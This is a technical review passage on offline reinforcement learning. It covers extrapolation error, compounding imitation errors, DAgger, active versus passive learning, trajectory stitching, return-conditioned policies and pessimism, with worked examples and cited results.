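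In the concurrent experiment, the two agents had the same algorithm and the same data, but only the first agent's value estimates were stable. This is probably because the first agent took the actions it overrated, and the results went into the log and corrected its estimates. If the second agent overrated a different action, nobody tried it, so the log had no result to correct the error. The comparison does not show how much of the second agent's error came from bootstrapping.

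The second agent failed on expert data, although copying the log worked well when the researchers tried it. A log of expert actions contains no examples of bad ones, so nothing in it lowers the agent's estimates of their value. The agent soon began choosing actions that the expert would not have taken.

Two further results support the diagnosis. Fujimoto and colleagues built an algorithm that chooses only among actions similar to the logged ones, with an adjustable limit on how far it can move from them. On the expert data, raising the limit lowered performance and made the value estimates less stable. They also tested plain DDPG on two small tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-jointed arm, and found that 5,000 steps of random actions were enough for it to learn. They attribute this to coverage, because random actions can reach most of the relevant states and actions in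 such small tasks.

### Whether the diagnosis still holds

DDPG had no protection against unfamiliar actions, but most later offline methods have some. *SMAC* (2026) sorts these protections into three kinds: keeping the policy close to the data, restricting the actions that can enter the target, and lowering the estimates of unseen actions. It still describes value estimation errors as the main problem that offline methods try to solve. *RankQ* (2026) warns that overestimation can hinder training or crash it, and that one popular form of pessimism can push estimates down without limit.

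Stable training in these methods would not count against the diagnosis, because their designers built them to avoid the conditions that cause the failure. A better test is to remove the protection and see which actions the learner prefers. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) reports such a test on four standard robot datasets. The researchers trained a value network only on logged pairs and used the logged next action in the target, so no maximum over unseen actions could inflate the values during training. They then trained a policy to choose the actions the network rated highest.

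The logged actions averaged between 0.62 and 0.84 of the largest possible size, while the chosen actions averaged between 0.95 and 0.99, at the edge of what the robots could do. Layer normalisation, a common way of stabilising networks, barely changed this. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* attributes the pattern to how common neural networks extrapolate. Beyond their data they behave almost like straight lines, so if the estimated values are rising at the boundary of the data, they keep rising outside it.

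Unlike the random errors in the example of the 100 actions, the errors here follow a trend, which leads the search for the highest estimate away from the data. Extra dimensions make the problem worse, since a false rise in any one of them is enough to mislead the search. However, the size of the chosen actions alone does not prove that they were bad, because a large movement is sometimes the right one.

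*Towards an Adaptive Social Game-Playing Robot* (2025) compares the average return in a log of games with the values that several offline algorithms, trained on that log, estimated for the starting states. The average return was −1.36, and the algorithms' average estimates were generally higher. NFQ, an older form of Q-learning with neural networks, gave estimates that were far too high and very unstable, while conservative Q-learning, a pessimistic method, came closest. But −1.36 is the return of the policy that produced the log, and a better learned policy would deserve a higher estimate, so a moderate gap is weak evidence of overestimation. A gap as extreme and unstable as NFQ's is harder to explain as improvement.

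Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, studied policies that build each action out of random noise in several small steps. They trained the value network on logged actions only and used it to steer the policy when it acted. An existing steering method that evaluates the half-built actions, which are unlike anything in the network's training data, performed poorly in their tests. Their own method did better by estimating the finished action first and evaluating that estimate. Even a value network trained without bootstrapping from unseen actions can therefore steer a policy badly if it is later used to evaluate such actions.

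Some unseen actions may be better than the logged ones, and *Beyond Penalization* (2026) tries to separate these from the harmful ones. The researchers sampled 10,000 states from a log, used their learned policy to choose an action in each, and compared the value estimates. Estimates were clearly higher for the unseen actions their method classed as beneficial than for those it classed as detrimental. But these estimates come from the learner's own value network, which would also give an overrated action a high estimate. To tell good actions from overrated ones, the researchers would need the returns an agent got after taking them.

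## What a learner gains from its own experience

The third and fourth premises are that a policy's own choices take it into unfamiliar states and that an offline learner cannot correct the errors it makes there. The best way to test this is to compare two learners that differ only in whether they interact with their environment. Researchers have made such comparisons for imitation, for pairs of identical game-playing programs, and for the amount of data needed to find a good policy.

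### How small mistakes add up

Imitation learning is a good place to start because the learner only predicts an expert's actions and makes no value estimates that could be too high. If it predicts well on the expert's data but acts badly, this is probably because it has reached states the expert did not.

Suppose a task has H steps, and on the expert's trajectories the learner picks a wrong action with an average probability of ε per step. Until its first mistake, it stays in the kind of states it was trained on. A mistake may take it to a state the expert never visited, and in the worst case it then gets every later step wrong.

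1. The chance of at least one mistake during the task is at most Hε.
2. A trajectory with a mistake in it contains at most H mistakes.
3. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most Hε × H = H²ε.

With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, this comes to 10 mistakes. If the first mistake is equally likely at every step, the worst case is about half that, but it still grows with the square of the task's length. Ross and Bagnell (2010) derived this quadratic growth in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, and some tasks do behave this way. In one example, a program learns to predict each item in a sequence from the correct previous item, but in use it has only its own previous prediction. With the same number of steps and error rate, the expected number of mistakes is 4.7, compared with 0.1 if the program always had the correct previous item.

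Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Train a policy to copy the expert's trajectories.
2. Run the policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what they would do in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the dataset, train a new policy on all of it, and go back to step 2.

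Let ε now be the learner's error rate in the states it reaches by its own actions, and let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Suppose the expert performs the whole task, then hands it over to the learner one step at a time, starting with the first. Each handover changes the action at a single step. The learner gets that step wrong with an average probability of ε, and a wrong action adds at most u to the total cost. After H handovers the learner performs every step, and the total cost has risen by at most uHε on average. If the cost is the number of wrong actions, u is 1 and the bound is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 mistakes.

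The fall from 10 to 0.1 depends on two conditions. The learner must be able to reach the same error rate in the states it visits, which may be harder than those the expert visits, and its mistakes must be recoverable. If one wrong turn sends a car over a cliff, even the expert cannot recover. In that case u can be as large as H, and the advantage disappears.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space. A human drove, and a simple linear controller learned to predict the steering from a small image of the screen. Training on more laps of human driving did not improve the controller, because the laps were nearly all alike and included few examples of recovering from mistakes. With DAgger, the controller almost never fell off the track after five rounds of about 1,000 images each, and never after 15 rounds.

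In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could simulate the results of its actions. The controller that copied it often got stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped from some distance away, so the data had no examples of getting past an obstacle at close range. DAgger's early policies also got stuck, but the planner then supplied the right action for those situations, and later policies learned to get free.

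The gain was smaller in handwriting recognition, where a program reads a word letter by letter and uses each guess to help identify the next letter. DAgger raised the program's accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%. The previous guess is only a small part of the input, so a wrong guess does not make the input very different from the training data.

In DAgger, the learner acts for itself, but an expert also supplies the right action in every new state. The comparisons do not separate the benefit of acting from the benefit of the expert's help, so these experiments do not show that a learner improves just by acting.

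### When copying is enough

The H²ε bound takes the error rate per step as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, instead studied how many expert trajectories a learner needs, and found that plain copying can do much better than the bound suggests.

Let p be the probability that learner and expert disagree at least once in a trajectory. Until they first disagree, they take the same actions and visit the same states, so p is the same whichever of them is in control. Drift after the first disagreement can lower the reward, but it cannot increase p. If the total reward of a trajectory lies between 0 and R, a disagreement reduces it by at most R, so the expected loss is at most pR. For a task of 100 steps worth up to 1 each, a p of 0.001 gives an expected loss of at most 0.1, even without any data from the learner's own states.

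The remaining question is how quickly p falls as the data grow. Foster and colleagues train the policy with the logarithmic loss, which is log(1/q) when the policy gives probability q to the expert's action. Added up over a trajectory, it measures how likely the policy is to reproduce the whole sequence of actions. Suppose there are n trajectories from an expert who always takes the same action in the same state, and the learner chooses among N candidate policies that include the expert's. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is then at most

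8R log(2N/δ) / n

With 1,000 trajectories, a million candidates and δ = 0.05, this is 14% of R, whether the task has ten steps or ten thousand.

However, N can itself depend on the horizon H. If the learner has to choose a separate policy for every step, the number of combinations grows exponentially with H. In the table, M is the number of candidate policies for a single step.

| Rewards | One policy for all steps | A separate policy for each step |
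|---|---|---|
| Total of at most R, however long the task | R log N / n | HR log M / n |
| Up to 1 at every step | H log N / n | H² log M / n |

DAgger can still improve on copying when each step has its own policy and mistakes are recoverable. But Foster and colleagues prove that no interactive method beats copying in general when the policy uses the same parameters at every step, as nearly all practical systems do. They also show that if the expert acts partly at random, the number of trajectories needed can grow with H², with or without interaction.

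In one set of experiments, neural networks learned to imitate other networks with the same architecture. Making the task longer did not noticeably increase the loss in a walking simulation or in the Atari game BeamRider. It did increase the loss in a task that required closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences call for a more complex expert.

The learner had the same architecture as the expert, so it could always represent the expert's policy exactly. When a learner cannot do this, the horizon can matter again. If even the best policy it can represent has an error rate of ε per step, a learner that minimises its mistakes may lose on the order of H²ε in total reward over H steps when every step carries a reward. The linear kart controller probably could not have matched a human driver exactly, so its failure is compatible with the theory.

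Interaction can also help in ways unrelated to the horizon. In one of the paper's examples, the expert's first action is very hard to predict, but a mistake is easy to repair at the second step. An interactive learner can give up on the first action and learn the repair, while an offline learner has to learn the first action. In another example, a state that the expert never visits would reveal which of two policies the expert is following. A learner that deliberately visits that state finds out at once. DAgger does not, because neither the expert nor the learner imitating it goes there. Foster and colleagues call these examples somewhat contrived.

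### Continuous actions

The argument about whole trajectories works for actions a learner can match exactly, such as pressing a button, but not for setting a steering angle. A learner may predict every angle to within a thousandth of a degree and still never match one exactly, so p is 1 however good the policy is.

In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that small errors can then grow exponentially. Their result covers both imitation learning and offline reinforcement learning, even if the learner knows the cost function.

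In a simplified version of one of their examples, x is a vehicle's distance from its path and u is the steering correction. The next distance is either 1.1x + u or −1.1x + u, and the learner is not told which. The correction u = −1.1x removes the error in the first case and more than doubles it in the second. Any other correction proportional to x also lets the error grow by at least 10% per step in one of the two cases, which makes it at least about 14,000 times as large after 100 steps. More demonstrations do not help, because the expert stays exactly on the path, where x is 0 and the two cases look the same, but a single step taken from off the path would show which case holds.

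The paper's main theorem concerns smooth policies that either use no randomness or add the same kind of noise in every state. Even for some systems that would settle down if left alone, the error of any such policy grows in proportion to 1.05^H over H steps, or about 130-fold over 100 steps, until it reaches a limit. If the system can be unstable without control and has enough dimensions, the factor is 2^H, and no algorithm that learns only from the expert's data can avoid this growth.

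The researchers also trained policies on a simulated system of the first kind. As training continued, the policies' error on held-out expert data fell, but their error when controlling the system rose. Policies that committed to several actions at a time avoided exponential error growth, probably because the system had time to settle while each group of actions ran.

A learner does not need interaction if the expert's data are varied enough. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that copying avoids exponential growth in error when the expert's trajectories are well spread out, for instance because random disturbances keep pushing the expert off course. The log then contains the corrections that the learner would otherwise have to discover. Some tasks with continuous actions also don't behave like the worst case. Foster and colleagues used a walking simulation with continuous actions and found no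 noticeable increase in loss on longer walks.

### Two agents, one stream of data

In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein raised ten pairs of kittens in the dark and gave them visual experience on a carousel. One kitten of each pair walked, and its movements carried the other around, so both received similar visual stimulation. The kittens that had walked did normally on later tests of visually guided behaviour, such as reaching out a paw towards a surface, but the passengers failed.

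Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made a similar comparison between programs and extended the concurrent experiment with the hopping robot to many more tasks. An active agent plays a video game and learns from the records of its play. A passive agent with the same architecture and learning rule, but different random starting weights, trains on the same batches of records in the same order. It plays only in tests, and it does not learn from those. Both agents use Double DQN, which combines double Q-learning with neural networks.

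The researchers ran this experiment on 57 Atari games, for 200 million steps each. The passive agent generally did much worse than the active one, although the same data had been good enough for an identical learner. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average. Their value estimates tended to be similar for the actions the active agent usually took, and less similar for other actions. In about 12 games, the passive agent strongly overestimated the value of some actions, and the overestimates kept growing.

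Disagreement is not always harmful, because two actions may be equally good. The passive agent learned to play Pong well. The game has only three actions, and in many situations a wrong one has no lasting effect.

To remove the difference in starting weights, the researchers trained a single agent for part of the run and then copied its network. The original stopped learning but kept playing, and the copy trained on the data from those games. The copy thus started with a well-trained policy and learned from data that the same policy had produced. Its performance soon collapsed in all but the easiest games. In another version, the copy trained on a fixed dataset from the original's last million training steps, which came from many successive versions of the policy. The decline was slower but just as clear.

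### Looking for the cause

Bootstrapping was an obvious possible cause of the passive agent's weaker performance, since it can spread an overestimate from one action to others. The researchers tested this by computing the passive agent's targets from the active agent's value estimates. This stopped the passive agent from overestimating values relative to the active agent, but its scores improved only a little.

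Ostrovski and colleagues also removed bootstrapping and trained a copied agent to predict the returns that followed each recorded action. It learned to predict them well, but its play still collapsed. They conclude that bootstrapping makes the problem worse but does not cause it. They blame the combination of data with too few examples of some actions and a neural network that extrapolates wrongly to those actions.

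An invented example shows how an agent can predict well and still play badly. In some state, the original agent correctly values moving left at 10 and moving right at 9. It nearly always moves left, so the log has many examples of left and very few of right. Training the copy changes weights that affect both estimates. The many examples of left keep that estimate close to 10, but with so few examples to correct it, the estimate for right may drift to 10.3. The copy's average error on the log is still small, but it now moves right, which leads to states where it has even fewer examples. An agent in control of the game would correct the estimate after moving right and seeing the result.

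Several other results fit this explanation. When the active agent took more random actions, the passive agent did better relative to it, since the data then covered more alternatives. Randomness in the game itself, which sometimes repeated the previous action instead of the chosen one, had no substantial effect. A larger store of past play helped the passive agent somewhat, but mostly delayed its decline. Extra training on the same data made it worse, so its poor results were not due to too little training.

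The gap between the agents also depended on network size. On small control tasks, it was smaller with wider networks and larger with deeper ones. In the Atari games, the passive agent did better the more layers it shared with the active agent, and did about as well as the active agent when it trained only the final layer and shared the rest. In another test, training the passive agent to match the active agent's estimates for every action, including those the active agent had not taken, greatly reduced the gap and in some games closed it.

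Finally, the researchers let the passive agent play and mixed its own records into its training data. The gap shrank substantially when these records made up 10 to 20% of the data, and it disappeared at 50%. This is the paper's most direct evidence that interaction helps. It doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the agent seeing the results of its own mistakes and how much came from the added variety, which data from a third agent would also have provided. The results with the larger store of past play suggest that variety alone is not enough, but that store offered a different kind of variety.

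The experiments also do not show that every offline method fails in this way. Double DQN, like the DDPG algorithm that controlled the hopping robot, has no protection against actions that are rare in its data. Ostrovski and colleagues conjecture that learning to act with deep networks is unstable on almost any fixed distribution of data unless something strongly restrains the network. They note that earlier researchers had obtained good offline results on Atari, and suggest that this was because their datasets were much larger, with up to 200 million steps compared with one million in the passive agent's usual store.

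### The price of choosing the data in advance

The passive agent at least received data from an agent that was learning the game and changing what it did accordingly. Often the data come from a policy that somebody fixed beforehand. Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much data a learner needs in that case. They allow the best possible choice of behaviour policy, as long as nobody adapts it to the environment. With S states, A actions and H steps, the number of episodes needed in the worst case is at least of the order of

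A^min(S − 1, H) / ε²

where ε is now the amount by which the learned policy may fall short of the best one.

The proof uses a kind of combination lock. Such a lock might have 20 steps, with four buttons at each step. The right button leads to the next step, and a wrong one leads to a dead end, where the learner stays until the next attempt. The only reward comes after the last right button, and it may be good or bad. The 20 steps and the dead end make 21 states, so the exponent is 20.

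A learner that knows nothing about the lock has no better strategy at the start than pressing buttons at random. Each attempt has a 1 in 4²⁰ chance of getting all the way through, so the learner needs about 1.1 × 10¹² attempts on average to see the reward once. If the reward varies at random, the learner has to see it several times, which is why the formula contains ε².

A learner that remembers its progress has a much easier task. It tries a button at the first step. If the button is wrong, it tries another on the next attempt. Once it finds the right one, it moves on to the second step. It needs at most four tries at each of the 20 steps, or 80 in total.

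The offline learner can also work out part of the combination from the log. A log of a billion random attempts would typically reveal about the first 15 buttons. But the people collecting the data would have kept pressing random buttons at the first step long after the log contained the right one.

Even one chance to revise the behaviour policy would help a great deal. On average, about a million random attempts would find the first ten buttons. If every later attempt began with those ten, another million or so would find the rest. But the number of attempts would still grow exponentially with the length of the lock. A 40-step lock would take about a trillion in each of the two rounds.

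Starting from a good policy does not necessarily help. Suppose a behaviour policy already earns nearly as much as possible, and the only way to improve it is to open a lock with a modest reward inside. Its past success gives no information about the combination. Xiao and colleagues prove that halving the remaining shortfall can still take exponentially many episodes. The worst case is even worse when the behaviour policy favours some buttons over others. If it presses one of the four buttons only 10% of the time, and the combination is that button at every step, opening the lock takes 10²⁰ attempts on average.

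The same paper cites a similar earlier result by Andrea Zanette for learners that estimate values as weighted sums of given features. In that setting, an exponential gap between passive and active learning remains even if the passive learner can sample any states and actions it chooses in advance.

With a simulator that could start the lock at any step, 80 records would cover every button at every step and reveal the whole combination, even if the trials were all chosen in advance. Xiao and colleagues show that with finitely many states and actions, the amount of data needed grows only polynomially if it can be collected directly from any state-action pair. The growth becomes exponential when distant states must be reached by following a policy chosen without knowledge of how to get there. Even then, the amount stays manageable if the task has few steps or few states. For example, a three-step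 lock takes 64 random attempts on average.

The lower bound describes the worst case for data collected without knowledge of the environment. Doctors and drivers do not act at random, and their records may contain long sequences of good decisions that random trials would almost never produce. Similarly, a single recording of someone who knew the combination would be enough to open the 20-step lock. Xiao and colleagues observe that most encouraging results in offline reinforcement learning come from logs made by a noisy version of a nearly optimal policy, and they consider such logs unrealistic. How realistic they are depends on how much the people who made the log already knew.

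## In what sense the data sets a ceiling

A learner can sometimes do better than any trajectory in its log, by combining parts of several. The claim that a policy is "bounded by the log" can therefore refer to four different levels of performance:

1. The average logged behaviour is the mean return of the logged trajectories from a given start.
2. The best logged trajectory is the one with the highest return from that start.
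3. The best policy assembled from logged steps takes only actions that the log contains for each state, but it may take them from different trajectories. Combining trajectories in this way is called stitching.
4. The best policy in the environment may take any action at all.

In a deterministic environment, each level is at least as high as the one before. Randomness can break this order, because a lucky trajectory can have a higher return than any policy earns on average.

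### One junction, four levels

Suppose a log contains equal numbers of trips from two starting points, A and B, and every trip passes through a junction, M. The trips from A turn left at M and end with a return of 1, while the trips from B turn right and end with a return of 10. Going straight on would give a return of 20, but no trip in the log does so. The only reward comes at the end, rewards are not discounted, and nothing depends on chance.

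| Policy, starting from A | Return |
|---|---|
| Copying, with memory of the starting point | 1 |
| Copying, based on the current position only | 5.5 on average |
| Copying the best trajectory from A | 1 |
| Stitching | 10 |
| Best possible | 20 |

The first two levels are both 1 here because all trips from A are alike. If one in five trips had broken down on the way to M and earned nothing, the average would be 0.8, but the best trajectory would still earn 1.

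A copier that sees only its current position behaves the same way at M whether it started at A or B. Half of the logged trips turn left there and half turn right, so the copier turns each way half the time and averages 5.5. It stitches trips together only by accident, and its average depends on the mix of trips. If nine in ten trips had started at A, it would average only 1.9. Copying only the top half of trips by return would be worse, because those trips all start at B and the learner would have no data on how to leave A.

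Q-learning stitches by design. It learns from the log that turning left at M is worth 1 and turning right is worth 10. Its target for the step from A to M is the higher of the two, so that step is also worth 10, although no logged trip from A earned more than 1.

The return of 20 remains out of reach because, as with the untried action C, the log would be the same if the road straight ahead led to a crash.

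The gap between the best trajectory and the best stitched policy can be wide. For example, a route might have ten junctions, each with a good turn worth 1 and a bad turn worth 0, where both turns lead to the next junction. Drivers who choose at random average 5, and the best of ten such drivers averages about 7.4. Only one trip in 1,024 takes every good turn. Yet ten trips have a 99% chance of including every good turn at least once, which is enough for a stitching learner to score 10.

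Stitching assumes that what happens after M does not depend on how the driver got there. If cars from B arrive with a full tank and cars from A arrive nearly empty, the right turn may be worth 10 only to the cars from B. If the log left out the fuel level, the learner would estimate a return of 10 for cars from A, which they cannot get.

### The theorem for logged actions

Fujimoto and colleagues, whose experiments with the hopping robot showed how Q-learning fails on a fixed log, also proved when a restricted form of it succeeds. Their batch-constrained Q-learning uses the ordinary update with one change to the target:

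r + γ max Q(s′, a′), taken only over actions a′ that the log contains for state s′

The theorem requires a deterministic environment, in which the same action in the same state always has the same result. It also requires a coherent log, in which every next state is either the end of a trajectory or a state from which the log records a further step. A log of complete trajectories is always coherent. With suitable step sizes and repeated sampling of the whole log, the estimates then converge to the values of the best policy that takes only logged actions. From any state in the log, this policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy.

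When chance plays no part, one record of a step is enough to show what that step always does. The log therefore describes part of the environment accurately, and the learner finds the best route through that part.

The comparison with the behaviour policy assumes that the log contains every action the behaviour policy would take from there on. If drivers go straight on at M once in a thousand visits, and the log happens to contain no such trip, their true average may be higher than anything the learner can find.

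Chance weakens the theorem because a single record may be misleading. Suppose that turning right at M yields 10 one time in twenty and otherwise nothing, an average of 0.5. If the log has only one record of the right turn, from a successful trip, the learner will value the turn at 10 and choose it. It will then average half the reward of the drivers from A. The chance of this is only 5% with one such turn. With 20 such turns and one record of each, the chance that at least one record shows a 10 is 64%, and the learner will pick a turn that yielded 10. Fujimoto and colleagues show that a policy can be evaluated without error, whatever the rewards, only if the frequencies in the log match the true probabilities wherever the policy goes. In an environment with chance, that may take infinitely many records. Guarantees for such environments hold only approximately, and they depend on how often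 the log contains each step.

The theorem also assumes a finite number of states and actions. For robots, whose movements never repeat exactly, the same researchers used BCQ, their algorithm that chooses only among actions similar to the logged ones. In their 2019 tests, BCQ matched or outperformed the behaviour policy on every task. It did much better than the behaviour policy when that policy was an expert that acted at random 30% of the time and had noise added to its other actions. On expert data without the random actions or noise, copying the logged actions did best.

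### Asking for a high return

Some methods avoid value estimates. They train a model to predict the logged action from the state and the return that followed, then give it a high return as input when choosing actions. The best-known example is the Decision Transformer (2021). Because it does no bootstrapping, it cannot spread an overestimate from one step to another.

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out what such a model learns from unlimited data. The probability that it takes action a in state s when asked for a return of g is

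π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

where β is the behaviour policy, P(g | s, a) is how often a return of g followed that action, and P(g | s) is how often it followed that state.

In the junction example, a model asked for a return of 1 at A drives to M, turns left and gets 1. If it is asked for 10, the formula is undefined, because no trip from A returned 10 and so P(g | s) is zero. A real network will still output an action. If it reaches M, a model that uses only its current position will turn right. A Decision Transformer also uses earlier states, and its data contains no trip that came from A and turned right.

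One test of this used a point moving around a wall towards a goal. In an easier dataset, some trajectories led from the start to a crossing and others led from the crossing to the goal. A model that used only the current position did almost as well as value-based methods, while the Decision Transformer failed completely. The position-only model had succeeded by following the usual behaviour out of the start, and it failed too when the dataset also included trajectories that led from the start in a wrong direction. One of the value-based methods also struggled on this harder dataset.

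Chance causes a separate problem, which more data does not solve. Suppose one action always gives a return of 0.9, and a second gives 1 with a probability of 10% and otherwise 0. A model asked for a return of 1 always picks the second action, because only that action ever gave 1, and its average return is 0.1.

Asking for 0.9 would fix that case, but sometimes no request works. Suppose a good treatment succeeds 90% of the time and a bad one 10% of the time, and doctors give the good one to only 10% of patients and the bad one to the rest. Each treatment then accounts for half of the successes in the log. A model asked for success therefore gives each treatment half the time and succeeds with 50% of patients, well above the doctors' 18%. But the log contains enough information to reach 90%.

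When outcomes don't depend on chance, asking for the best possible return does produce the best policy, provided that the log contains trajectories with that return from every start. Such trajectories can be extremely rare. In one of the paper's examples, with four states and two actions in each, the number of trajectories needed grows as 10^(H/2) for a task of H steps, which is ten billion for 20 steps. A value-based method only needs each step to appear in the log. Predicting actions from returns can still be the better choice when data are scarce but good. On a log of 25 human demonstrations of handling a pen, the Decision Transformer outperformed the value-based methods, whose performance improved on a similar task with 5,000 expert trajectories.

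Later work has mostly tried to add the missing ability. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) lists several such methods, which generate intermediate waypoints, vary how much history the model receives, or relabel the logged returns using Q-learning. In the junction example, relabelling would raise the return for trips that start at A from 1 to 10. *QHyer* (2026) still shows the original weakness when it compares paths through a maze, using a log from several policies. The Decision Transformer's path strays and misses the goal, while a value-based method connects the segments.

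### When trajectories never meet

Real trajectories rarely pass through exactly the same state, so there may be no shared point where they can be joined. To join them, a neural network has to treat similar states as alike, which it can do with or without bootstrapping.

Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, compared agents that bootstrap with agents that learn from complete returns, in a grid where an agent carries boxes to targets. In one test, the agents practised moving boxes between neighbouring quarters of the grid and then had to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter. With one box, a bootstrapping agent succeeded almost every time, and those that learned from complete returns did much worse. With four boxes, the bootstrapping agent's success rate also fell to zero. It often moved one box ahead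 of the others, which created an arrangement it had never seen in training.

In a second test, the agents practised with one of three boxes already in place and then had to move all three. Nearly all the methods did well, including most of those without bootstrapping. Using larger networks reduced the remaining gap more than changing the method did.

These agents collected their own 500 million steps of data, so the results may not carry over to a fixed log. The results are still evidence against the view that only bootstrapping can stitch trajectories together. The four-box failure also shows that a policy can learn every part of a task and still leave the states it was trained on when it combines them.

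### Outvoting the demonstrators

A learner can sometimes outperform all its demonstrators without using any rewards. Suppose three experts face three equally common situations, and each chooses wrongly in a different one, so each is right two thirds of the time. A learner that copies a random expert at each decision is also right two thirds of the time, but one that makes the experts' most common choice in each situation is right every time.

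*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proved that a model that reproduces the average of several experts' choices can never beat the best of them, if all the experts contribute equally in every situation. Lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls how often it picks less likely options, can change this. Near zero, the model nearly always picks the most likely option, which amounts to a majority vote among the experts.

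"Transcendence: Generative Models Can Outperform The Experts That Train Them" reports on models trained on the moves of online chess games, without access to the players' ratings. One model saw only players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. At a temperature near zero, the first two played at a rating of around 1500, but the third did not surpass its players. The paper attributes the third model's result to a lack of variety, because the stronger players' choices in common positions differed less. Sampling at a low temperature acts like a vote among the players, so it does not remove mistakes they all make.

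For the model trained on the weakest players, the lower temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points per move on average. The gain was over five points in some positions, which suggests that the lower temperature helped mainly by avoiding occasional blunders.

This kind of improvement depends on the most common action being a good one. In the junction example, if most trips turned left at M, a majority vote would turn left and earn 1. Likewise, the doctors who usually give the worse treatment would outvote those who give the better one. A learner that uses rewards can choose a less common action that earned more. Zhang and colleagues note that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts cannot.

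### One round of improvement or many

Value-based methods can improve on the log once or repeatedly. A one-step method estimates the value of each action, assuming the behaviour policy chooses every later action, then moves the policy towards the better actions. As *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains, such a method never has to evaluate a policy that takes actions outside the data. A repeated method then keeps estimating the values of the latest policy and improving it.

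A one-step learner can miss a stitched route. Suppose some of the trips from A took a side road with a return of 6, and left and right turns at M are still equally common. Under the logged behaviour, driving to M is worth 5.5, so a one-step learner takes the side road and gets a return of 6. In a second round, the learner evaluates the new policy, which would turn right at M. Driving to M is then worth 10, so the learner switches to that route.

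Every further round uses the same data, so the same errors remain. *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues, 2021) describes these errors as an extra reward mixed in with the real one. Each round finds a policy that collects more of this false reward, usually by moving further from the log, where the errors are larger. Value networks trained from scratch on separate data did not overestimate the same policies in this way, which supports the explanation.

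The comparison used D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets, mostly from simulated robots. A random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. In the table, "medium" data come from a partly trained policy. The repeated method trained fully in each round, while the continuous one alternated between very small updates to the values and to the policy.

| Robot and data | Copying | One step | Repeated | Continuous |
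|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 42.1 | 55.6 | 40.8 | 47.4 |
| Walker, medium | 70.2 | 85.6 | 75.9 | 75.4 |
| Hopper, medium | 49.8 | 83.3 | 53.0 | 54.2 |
| Hopper, medium and expert | 48.1 | 102.1 | 101.3 | 82.7 |
| HalfCheetah, random | 2.2 | 6.9 | 13.7 | 16.3 |
| Hopper, random | 2.6 | 7.8 | 15.4 | 9.7 |

Learned policies clearly did better than copying the data, and one step of improvement was usually enough. Repeated improvement did better on random data, probably because random actions cover more alternatives and so leave smaller errors. Even so, scores on random data stayed far below those on better data. Each method's settings were chosen by testing its policies in the simulator, so a learner that has only the logged data might do worse.

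*Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (Choi, Cho and Hong, September 2026) starts from TD3+BC, a method that rewards high estimated values and penalises distance from the logged actions. It replaces the single policy with a chain of up to four. The first policy stays close to the logged actions, each later one stays close to its predecessor, and only the last is deployed. All the policies share one value network, which is updated throughout training, so a "step" here is a stage in moving the policy rather than a new round of evaluation.

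On nine D4RL tasks, when the total allowance for movement, T, was at most 1.5, the single policy averaged 66.6 and the chain of four averaged 69.1. For T between 1.5 and 10, the averages were 41.9 and 79.9, and above 10 they were 19.3 and 41.4. Taking several small steps therefore made little difference when the allowance was small, but prevented many failures when it was larger.

The stepwise movement may not be the reason. When Choi and colleagues tied the later policies to the first one instead of to their predecessors, the average score hardly changed. Another possible reason is that the first policy supplies the actions for the value network's targets. It gets a quarter of the total allowance, so it stays closer to the log than a single policy would, while the last policy can move further away. They did not test whether this made the value estimates more accurate. They also found no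 reliable way to choose T in advance, since values of T that suited two of the robots gave mixed results on the third.

Scores like these measure how much a policy has improved on its log, but not how close it has come to the best policy the logged steps allow, which is unknown for these robots. A low score may therefore be due to the method rather than the data. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), which covers 114 datasets, found that careful tuning raised scores well above published results and changed the ranking of the algorithms. Some of the limits that earlier studies attributed to the data thus came from how researchers had set up the training.

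## What can be guaranteed: coverage and caution

Benchmark scores measure performance on the logs researchers tested, while a guarantee applies to every environment of a given kind. Before anyone tries a learned policy, the guarantee bounds how much worse it can be than some other policy. The strength of the guarantee depends on how well the log covers the policies of interest and on how the learning algorithm handles uncertain value estimates.

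### Overrating and underrating

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, begin with any decision in which somebody picks the option with the highest score. Let f(x) be the true value of option x and g(x) its score. If x∗ is the best option and x̂ the chosen one, then

f(x∗) − f(x̂) ≤ min over x of [ f(x∗) − g(x) ] + max over x of [ g(x) − f(x) ]

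The left side is the regret. To derive the bound, we add and subtract the score of the chosen option, which splits the regret into f(x∗) − g(x̂) and g(x̂) − f(x̂). The chosen option has the highest score, so f(x∗) − g(x̂) equals the minimum on the right. The other part is how much the score overrates the chosen option, which cannot exceed the largest overestimate of any option.

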